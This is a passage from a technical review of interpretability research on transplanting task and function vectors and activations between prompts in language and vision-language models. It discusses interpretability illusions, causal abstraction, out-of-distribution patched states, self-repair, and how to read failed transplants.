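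The synonym swap has to override the recipient prompt, which explicitly asks for an opposite. Quirke's function vector failed in that setting, but Quirke only added a vector, whereas these researchers also suppressed the competing features. They inserted the synonym features at six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the swap only began to work at about four times. This threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese, which suggests that the English-derived features work about as well in the other two languages as in English.

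Since the answers came out in French and Chinese, the swap cannot have copied an English answer. But this is a case study of one request, and the researchers do not report a control with unrelated features at six times their usual strength. They also found that English acts as a kind of default, since the multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages.

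### From text to pictures

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took task vectors from text examples and inserted them into prompts that contained only an image. For example, the donor prompt might list countries with their capitals, and the recipient prompt would show a picture representing a country. The other tasks were to give a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for an animal's young, and a food's color and flavor. Every answer was a short piece of text.

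The researchers chose the layer using separate validation data and tested three models, each on 100 queries per task. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
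| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

The vector did much better than the text examples it came from, partly because the models often just described the image when text examples preceded it. The transplant made them apply the task instead. In Idefics2, the text vector also did better than real image examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model has to recognize what is in an image before it can infer the task, which may make image vectors noisier.

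Some failures don't show in the averages. In LLaVA, the vector scored 18% for animal young and 31% for flavors, exactly the same as always giving the most common answer. Capitals are better evidence because that baseline scored 0%, while the vector scored 61% in Idefics2 and 31–32% in the other two models. However, the main comparison does not include a vector for a different task, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain on colors and flavors comes from getting the model to answer with one word instead of a description.

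Luo and colleagues also extracted vectors from written instructions and applied them to images in Idefics2. Averaging an instruction vector with an example vector worked better than examples alone when there were few examples. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of vectors hold partly different information.

#### From a language model to its vision-language descendant

LLaVA and Idefics2 add vision to existing language models, Vicuna and Mistral. Luo and colleagues extracted vectors from these text-only models and inserted them into the vision models on image prompts. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2, slightly higher than when the vision models used their own text vectors.

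Vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Vicuna and LLaVA, and 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2. Vectors for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.58, so a large part of every vector is common to all tasks. Further training on images evidently left the task representations largely unchanged. The models in each pair started from the same weights, so the result does not extend to models with unrelated training.

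### The change that most of these tests leave out

Of the changes tested, new content words weaken transplants least. The clearest evidence is from Wessel's Llama results, where donor and recipient shared no tokens and the effect was just as strong. Rewording a question usually weakens the effect only slightly, and several kinds of information transfer between languages and from text to images. Still, each of these changes can weaken a transplant. Some Spanish vectors lost most of their benefit in a new template, the induction heads in Qwen lost half their effect with new tokens, and the swaps in Claude needed several times the normal strength.

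None of these studies moved a task vector between prompts that call for different kinds of answers. Only Dumas and colleagues changed the kind of answer, by moving states from translation prompts into a prompt for a definition, but those states carried the meaning of a word. A prompt can use a French sentence, a symbolic template or a photograph and still call for a word. A multiple-choice question looks more like an English word list than a photograph does, but it calls for a letter. This may be why vectors that transfer from text to images still fail between two kinds of English prompts. If so, the vectors depend more on what the model must do next than on how the prompt presents the task.

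The results don't yet show which of these changes are hardest for a transplant to work across. Laiyk and colleagues measured ranks, Dumas and colleagues measured probabilities, and the others measured accuracy, sometimes only on queries the model was known to solve. The studies also used different models and transplanted different things, from a single word's meaning to a whole task. A direct comparison would use one vector in one model and change the template, language, modality and answer format separately, with a wrong-task vector as a matched control each time.

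## Does a successful transplant use the model's normal pathway?

A transplant can carry the intended task into a new prompt but change the answer through connections that the model doesn't normally use. Such a transplant shows what a researcher can make the model do, but it doesn't show how the model does the task on its own. The clearest demonstrations of this come from experiments that replace only part of an activation.

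### A patch that creates its own route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, it computes three hidden values and then a weighted sum:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds $x$, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second unit has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, meaning its value is 0 for every input.

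Suppose that the donor input is 5 and the recipient input is 1. A researcher patches only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which replaces the recipient's component along $v$ with the donor's and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_r + \big[v \cdot (h_d - h_r)\big]\,v = (1, 0, 1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \tfrac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt 2} = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first unit and added part of it to the dormant second unit. Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and patching only the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

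Language models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix compresses their activity into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on later layers, though activity along them can still differ between prompts.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. Given a text in which Mary and John visit a store, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

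The researchers searched for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which direction to swap so that the patched model gives a chosen answer. The donor and recipient differed in the order of the two names, and a successful patch would make "John" the more likely answer. The table shows the percentage of the original log-odds in favor of "Mary" that each patch removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that "John", the wrong name, is more likely.

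| What the patch replaced | Log-odds removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

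Copying only the learned direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the log-odds, but copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component that cannot itself affect later layers. DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, so DAS's success is not evidence that the layer had learned anything about names.

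The evidence for use of the normal pathway was much stronger for the direction in the residual stream. Every direction there can affect later parts of the model, so the researchers removed the part of this one that the three main name-copying heads ignore, and most of the effect remained. The direction was also similar to the one those heads' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78). The same search method can therefore find directions that use the normal pathway as well as directions that don't.

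In GPT-2 XL, the team found similar directions for facts, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and copying the whole MLP activation barely changed the answer. This helps explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing one MLP's weights even in layers that don't seem to store it, since an edit can create a new route to the answer.

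### Are these effects illusions?

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label and make three objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

They first argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the third unit of the toy network as an illusion, though this unit is supposed to be the genuine route. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a disconnected part, because changes along $(0, -1, 2)$ don't affect the output. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

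However, the loss comes from the vector's reduced length, and Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1. Patching along the rescaled vector, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their objection. Removing the disconnected part of the supposedly illusory direction leaves a vector on the same line, so it also gives 5 once rescaled. With rescaling, the test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that their labels for the toy units depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

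The second objection is that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the log-odds without changing the answer. But GPT-2's preference for the right name was much stronger than in this example, with odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the average log-odds reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which clearly weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of it is important.

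The experiments on facts trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may mean only "return this answer" and would probably fail on other facts. This is a serious weakness of the factual experiments, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Both sides accept that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they disagree about what these directions reveal about the model. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that the patch isolates one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights and partly because nearly every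 MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The two sides have no agreed definition of a true mechanism that would settle the disagreement.

### Transplants of whole heads and whole states

Most transplants in the debate over task representations copy the output of whole heads or a whole residual-stream state. In the toy network, copying the whole state changes (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5), and the third unit carries the signal as usual.

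Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have an effect that the whole lacks. Let $\Delta$ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let $w$ be the gradient of the donor answer's log-odds. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole state. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the whole state has no effect. But patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of ½, and patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −½. A method that searches for a large effect will pick the first direction and leave out the one that cancels it.

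In many trained models, transplanting a single learned direction moves the output further than copying the donor's whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the donor's log-odds exactly. DAS is usually trained to make the donor's answer as likely as possible, and the direction it learned this way typically moved the log-odds 1.64 to 3.00 times as far as copying the whole state, depending on the model. When they instead trained it to match the donor's effect, the result was typically within 3% of the whole-state effect, so most of the excess came from the usual training objective.

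In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole layer-10 state at that word moved the answer about 10% as far as replacing the entire review, while using a learned direction instead moved it 86% as far. When the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%, so it had worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to other positions, including the verb.

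Comparing a direction with the whole state measures how much larger the direction's effect is, but it doesn't identify which pathway produces the effect. In the toy network, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole state.

Transplanting a whole state avoids the problem of selectively choosing a direction, but it can still create unusual combinations, because the donor's state at one token position is mixed with the recipient's states at the others. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at only the adjective and verb of a review moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review did. Transplanting a single head's output can also separate it from the output of another head that normally cancels it.

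Inserting a function vector is less like swapping a whole state. The summed vector may never have occurred in any donor run, so we can't argue that the model itself computed the inserted state.

### States outside the model's normal range

A patched state may be unusual even if each of its parts is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center and so outside the disc.

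They then examined three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into features), and a variant of DAS. All three produced states whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. The unusual part of a state may do no harm if later layers ignore it.

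The harmful case is a state that activates a hidden pathway, meaning a component that stays silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with four inputs and three units:

$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_3 = [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+$$

Here $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to 0, and the network assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the B states should make the network classify them as A.

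| State | Values | Active unit |
|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | $u_1$ |
| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | $u_2$ |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | None |
| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | None |
| First B example plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | $u_3$ |
| Second B example plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | $u_1$ |
| Average of the two A examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | None |

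The patch works both times, but the first time it works through $u_3$, which no natural input activates. The same vector can therefore take a normal route in one recipient and an artificial one in another. The last row, calculated from the same weights, shows a different risk for transplants that average over donors, which is that the network does not classify the average of two A states as A.

Grant and colleagues demonstrated hidden pathways only in constructed examples, so it is unclear how often such pathways explain successful patches in language models. They also warn that a hidden pathway may have no visible effect on the prompts tested but change the answer on others.

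The choice of recipient can also create unusual states, which may be one reason Zhang and Nanda got different results when they corrupted prompts with random noise than when they swapped words. The choice of metric can affect the results too. If a patch halves an answer's probability from 0.02% to 0.01%, the probability falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but its natural logarithm falls by 0.69, so a researcher who measures probability will probably miss the effect.

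One way to detect unusual states is to measure their distance from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each direction normally varies:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the patched activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. The library flags distances above 2 by default, which is a low threshold for long vectors. If activations with $n$ entries are normally distributed, $D^2$ averages $n$, so an ordinary activation with 4,096 entries would have a distance of about 64. Setting the threshold from natural activations that the researcher did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is safer.

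Researchers can also discourage unusual states when they train a subspace. Grant and colleagues penalized transplanted states for their distance from natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy. In synthetic tasks, subspaces with less divergence also worked better on new classes. The researchers caution that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway.

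### Self-repair and backup heads

Even when a patch leaves the inserted state within its normal range, the rest of the network may react to the change. When researchers disable a component, later ones may partly compensate for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this self-repair in several model families when single attention heads are disabled on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

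Part of the compensation that follows a removal doesn't require a backup component. Before the final output, the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4, which gives it a length of 5. After rescaling to length 1, they contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the second, the first contributes 1.0, even though the component that produced it did nothing different. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 12 to the original stream has the opposite effect. It raises the total length to 13, so after rescaling, each original contribution is only 5/13, or 38%, of what it was. A large transplant can therefore weaken the recipient's own cues through its size alone.

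Other forms of self-repair do involve particular components. Rushing and Nanda identified small sets of neurons that counteract the loss. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled three heads that copy the right name, two heads that normally make that name less likely accounted for 39% of the repair. Separate backup heads, which did not have large negative effects in normal runs, began to support the right name.

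Self-repair can hide a transplant's effect, because later heads may restore the recipient's answer after the transplant replaces a head's output. It can also make a successful transplant misleading, because a transplant that restores the right answer in a scrambled prompt may do so through backup heads that contribute little when the examples are intact. Opiełka and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that concept-vector heads matter only when the main mechanism fails.

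### Causal abstraction and its alignment maps

Causal abstraction formally defines when interventions support the claim that a network implements an algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' theory, the researcher specifies an algorithm and aligns each of its variables with part of the network's state. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a variable should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

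For in-context learning, the algorithm might infer a task $t$ from the examples and apply it to the query. A transplant sets $t$ to the donor's value while keeping the recipient's query. If the donor calls for antonyms and the recipient asks about "clean", the algorithm predicts "dirty". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of donor–recipient pairs for which the network agrees:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(r_i;\ Z \leftarrow Z(d_i)) = A(r_i;\ t \leftarrow t(d_i))\,\big]$$

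$N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $Z$ the part of the network aligned with $t$, and $d_i$ and $r_i$ the donor and recipient. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means the abstraction is approximate. As Wu and colleagues note, even a perfect score covers only the interventions researchers perform. To support a claim that a task representation works across formats, researchers therefore need to test donors and recipients in different formats, with the same alignment throughout.

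The aligned part $Z$ can be a set of neurons or a set of transformed coordinates. In the second case, a researcher transforms the state with an invertible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, swaps some of the transformed coordinates, and then transforms them back. DAS uses a rotation or a similar linear map, but the definition allows any invertible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is trivial when there is no limit on the map, because any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, the most important being that each layer preserves enough information to distinguish every input. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover information about the donor and the recipient, work out the algorithm's answer and choose a state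 that makes the network produce it, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map did.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task. With a neural network as the map, they reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training.

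#### How much does the objection matter?

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing whether a map generalizes is therefore one possible safeguard, but ordinary held-out data may not be enough, because their experiments already scored the maps on such data. Donors and recipients in a new format or language would be a harder test.

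Another reply is to allow only linear maps. These came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained Pythia model, so they distinguished it from a random one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small trained networks do. If large models also do this, a linear map would miss real variables, but allowing more complex maps would make the test less useful, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title.

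Restricting the map to be linear is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with a more flexible linear map than with a pure rotation.

Researchers can instead choose subspaces without optimizing for their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides the residual stream into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, on the argument that researchers can swap such parts without creating unusual combinations. Leaving the output out of the optimization avoids favoring subspaces that work through an artificial route, but near-independence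 doesn't guarantee that later layers use each part separately.

Sutter and colleagues' objection applies only weakly to a plain whole-state transplant, because such a transplant involves no learned map. Researchers may still try many layers, heads and strengths and report the best result, but this gives them far less freedom than training a neural network. The objection applies more strongly to transplants that use trained subspaces or vectors.

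### Telling a normal pathway from an artificial one

The best reference is a run in which the model does the task normally. If researchers insert an antonym vector into a prompt that ends in "clean →", the reference run would use a prompt with the same layout and query, but with real examples of antonyms. They can then compare how the two runs reach "dirty".

| Observation | Normal pathway | Artificial pathway |
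|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation at the same place | Has a similar effect | May have little or no effect |
| Removing the part of a direction that later layers cannot read | Leaves most of the effect | Removes most of it |
| Recording later heads and neurons | The same ones respond as in the reference run | Others respond, including some that are normally silent |
| Disabling the components used in the reference run | Weakens the transplant too | Leaves the transplant working |
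| Moving the patched state back into its natural range | Leaves most of the effect | May remove it |
| Repeating the search in a model with random weights | Finds nothing comparable | Finds an equally effective patch |

None of these observations is decisive alone. The toy network passes the first test, and backup heads can keep a transplant working after researchers disable the components it normally uses. The third and fourth observations are the most direct because they compare pathways rather than effect sizes.

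Researchers have judged most cross-context transplants by the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues' single-head experiments would be good ones to extend, since a head's output from multiple-choice prompts could help restore the right answer in an English list. If the same later heads and neurons respond to this transplanted output and to the list's own intact examples, and disabling them removes the effect of both, the two formats probably share a pathway from that head onward. If different components respond, the head's output works in both formats, but this doesn't show that the model normally processes them in the same way.

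## What a failed transplant shows

Suppose a vector extracted from English word lists has no effect when inserted into a multiple-choice question. The model may represent the task differently in the two formats. Or it may use one representation for both, and the researcher failed to capture it or inserted it where the rest of the network could not use it. Either would produce this null result, but only the first would mean that the original finding fails to generalize.

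*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists several reasons a patch can fail even when the mechanism is real. The inserted value may be incompatible with the recipient, redundant circuits may do the same job, or the behavior may depend on more than one activation.

### How much a failure should change a researcher's mind

The weight of a null result depends on how often the test would detect an abstract state that does exist. Let $\pi$ be the researcher's prior belief that the model has such a state, $s$ the chance that the test detects it if so, and $f$ the chance of an apparent success if not. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

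$$P(\text{abstract} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

This example uses an invented prior of 0.5 that a state is abstract and an invented false-positive rate of 10%. If the test detects abstract states 80% of the time, the probability that the state is abstract after a failed transplant is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 0.18. If the test detects them only 30% of the time, the probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44.

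| Detection rate (invented) | Belief before | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The weaker test is still worth running, because a success would raise belief to 0.75. But six independent failures of it would lower belief only about as much as one failure of the stronger test, since (0.7 / 0.9)⁶ and 0.2 / 0.9 are both about 0.22.

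Repeating one transplant on more prompts does not produce independent failures, because every repetition uses the same layer, position and strength. For example, Quirke's result of no successes in 32 trials put a tight limit on how often one vector works, but it was much weaker evidence that no vector would work. Nobody knows exactly how often a transplant test detects a real effect, so researchers must estimate this from positive controls and from what they know about how such tests miss real effects.

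### Wrong layer, wrong strength

Dumas and colleagues found that layers 12 to 16 were the only ones in Llama 2 7B where transplanting the state at the last token transferred the output language without the word. Testing only layers 5, 11, 17 and so on would have missed all five.

Researchers do search on grids like this to save computation. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when portable task representations appear as a model reads a prompt, using Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. In the largest Gemma model, they tried every sixth layer because attention in those layers covers the whole prompt. They would have missed a state that works only at the layers in between.

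An effect may also be spread over several layers. When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, they saw only a weak peak. Patching neighboring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

The strength of the insertion also affects whether a transplant works. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work on zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3, although the same procedure succeeded in Qwen3. But the method of Hendel and colleagues, which overwrites the whole state at the last token, worked in the same Gemma models on most of the same tasks, so Gemma 3 does have portable task representations that the function vectors failed to capture.

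Li and colleagues suspect that the vectors were too weak, because the residual stream in Gemma 3 grows in magnitude and the model normalizes it in its own way. Experiments on Gemma 2 make this plausible. Wessel multiplied function vectors by 25 before adding them to Gemma 2 2B, in the task where the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). On prompts without examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB, while random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes a search over strengths of up to 25 in Gemma 2 2B and up to 30 in larger versions. These experiments don't show that a larger multiplier would make the vectors work in Gemma 3.

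Even a good vector at the right strength needs working components downstream. When Wessel disabled the nine retrieval heads at the query position, accuracy with the vector fell from 86% to 13% for ABA and from 89% to 29% for ABB. A transplant could fail in the same way if the recipient prompt does not engage such heads.

### One token too early

Li and colleagues used prompts made of lines such as "Q: true" and "A: false". They took the state at each of five formatting tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the last colon before the answer) and inserted it at the same token of a prompt without examples, searching for the best layer each time. Only the state at the last colon reliably restored accuracy. The other four restored almost none on most of the 14 simple tasks. The team attributes the few partial successes mainly to answers that begin with the first word of the query.

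However, once the prompt had included a full example, a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the five tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks probably helped, but the classifier remained accurate on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues conclude that the model stays sensitive to the task throughout the prompt but forms a transferable representation "just in time", immediately before it answers. A researcher who transplanted the state at "A", one token earlier, would have seen almost no transfer.

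However, the main experiment changed the extraction and insertion points together, so a transplant might have failed because the model couldn't use the state at the token where it was inserted. To test this, the team also took states from the other tokens and inserted them at the last colon. The state from the colon after "Q" then partly restored some tasks, so the insertion point caused at least some of the original failures.

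Portable representations can also appear later than expected. Some prompts combined two tasks, as in "opponent, iDisk" → "ally, Apple". A state from the last colon supported the first answer but not the second. When the researchers inserted states from the matching commas in the examples, accuracy on the next answer reached 20% to 46%, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they inserted the colon's state at the comma. The representation of the second task evidently formed only when the second answer was due.

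Two of the 14 simple tasks transferred poorly in all three Gemma models: counting the colors among three words ("snake, gold, indigo" → "two") and counting the fruits. The models improved at counting with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. The Qwen3 models had trouble with the same tasks, as well as with French translation and picking the first of five words.

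The transplant may fail on counting because counting requires a running state that one token cannot hold. Li and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that overwriting a middle layer erases a count the model has already begun. This second explanation looks less likely because function vectors, which leave the existing state in place, also failed. Li and colleagues moved one token at one layer in most of their tests, and they acknowledge that a method covering several layers might succeed.

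Studies of how models track objects in boxes give more examples of position effects. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026), the prompts describe a swap between boxes and then ask about the contents. Patching the period after the swap affected answers only for the box mentioned there, while patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that in CodeLlama 13B, editing the signal for "removed" had no effect at the token that names the box but worked at the token that names the object.

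Some failures follow from the architecture alone. In "Ann loves pie", the model computes its state at "Ann" before it reads "pie", so transplanting that state cannot transfer the information that Ann loves pie. The test's detection rate is zero, so its failure is not evidence either way. As *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out, the earlier state may still have a causal role as an address that a later token uses to find the value.

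### Information spread over several positions

Some rules can be inferred only from several examples together. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B strings of letters to label 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. One example can suggest a rule like "name the capital", but one labeled string can't show that the cutoff is five characters.

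Copying the state at the last token worked for capitals but hardly at all for string length. The researchers then copied the states at the answers of all the examples into a prompt with different strings and random labels. For strings made up of the letters a and b, accuracy was as follows, with 0.50 expected from guessing:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real examples in the prompt | 0.78 |
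| State at the last token, from one prompt | 0.57 |
| State at the last token, averaged over prompts | 0.61 |
| States at all the example answers | 0.66 |

Moving all the answer states recovered a little over half of the improvement that real examples gave. It beat both versions of the single vector in four of the five tests, but the averaged vector did slightly better at classifying digits (0.62 against 0.60).

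Copying so many states comes close to copying the examples, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the states held more than the raw examples by removing the directions that encode string length. This badly reduced accuracy in early layers but made little difference in the middle layers, where the transplant works. The middle-layer states therefore seem to encode something closer to the rule.

The rank-one limit that Dong and colleagues describe also applies to a single vector, so the vector's failure on a two-way task is weak evidence that the model has not inferred the task.

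### Competing cues and unused information

A working vector can appear to fail when the recipient prompt already specifies another task, as Quirke's positive control showed in the override setting. The competing task may be much less obvious. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then gives the Bluesmobile as the query. The intended task is to name the maker, but North Korea also fits "name the country". In ambiguous prompts like this, the heads associated with the unintended task were more active than in control prompts. They call this evidence exploratory. An ambiguous prompt could weaken a transplant by diluting the task signal when used as the donor, or by introducing a competing task when used as the recipient.

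The model may also contain the information without using it well. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), open-weight models can encode new meanings defined in a prompt but still struggle to apply them. Transplanting such a representation would probably fail even between two prompts of the same kind.

It therefore helps to run the transplant within the original context first. If it fails there, a failure elsewhere is not evidence for or against context dependence. If it works there but not in the new context at any reasonable layer, position or strength, context dependence becomes more likely. The best evidence of context dependence is a specific output that an abstract state would not produce, such as the opening bracket that the model produced after "salty" when given a multiple-choice antonym vector.

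### How models bind entities to attributes

Research on binding provides some of the clearest cases of both abstract and context-dependent states. Told that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, a model has to keep track of who belongs with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. If labels combine with content by addition, the states for entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair $k$ are

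$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ represents the content and $b$ the label. Exchanging the labels of the two countries should then make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA 30B, it reduced accuracy on the original pairing from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the labels of the people as well restored the original pairing, with 97% to 99% accuracy, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

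The labels also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and added replacements estimated from other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same task | 0.88 |
| All the people listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colors and shapes | 0.71 |
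| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

A transplant can easily fail because it replaces too little of the relevant state. In a separate experiment, replacing the state of a person's name worked as expected, but replacing the state of a biography did not. The researchers had replaced only the biography's first token, although the information spanned a whole sentence.

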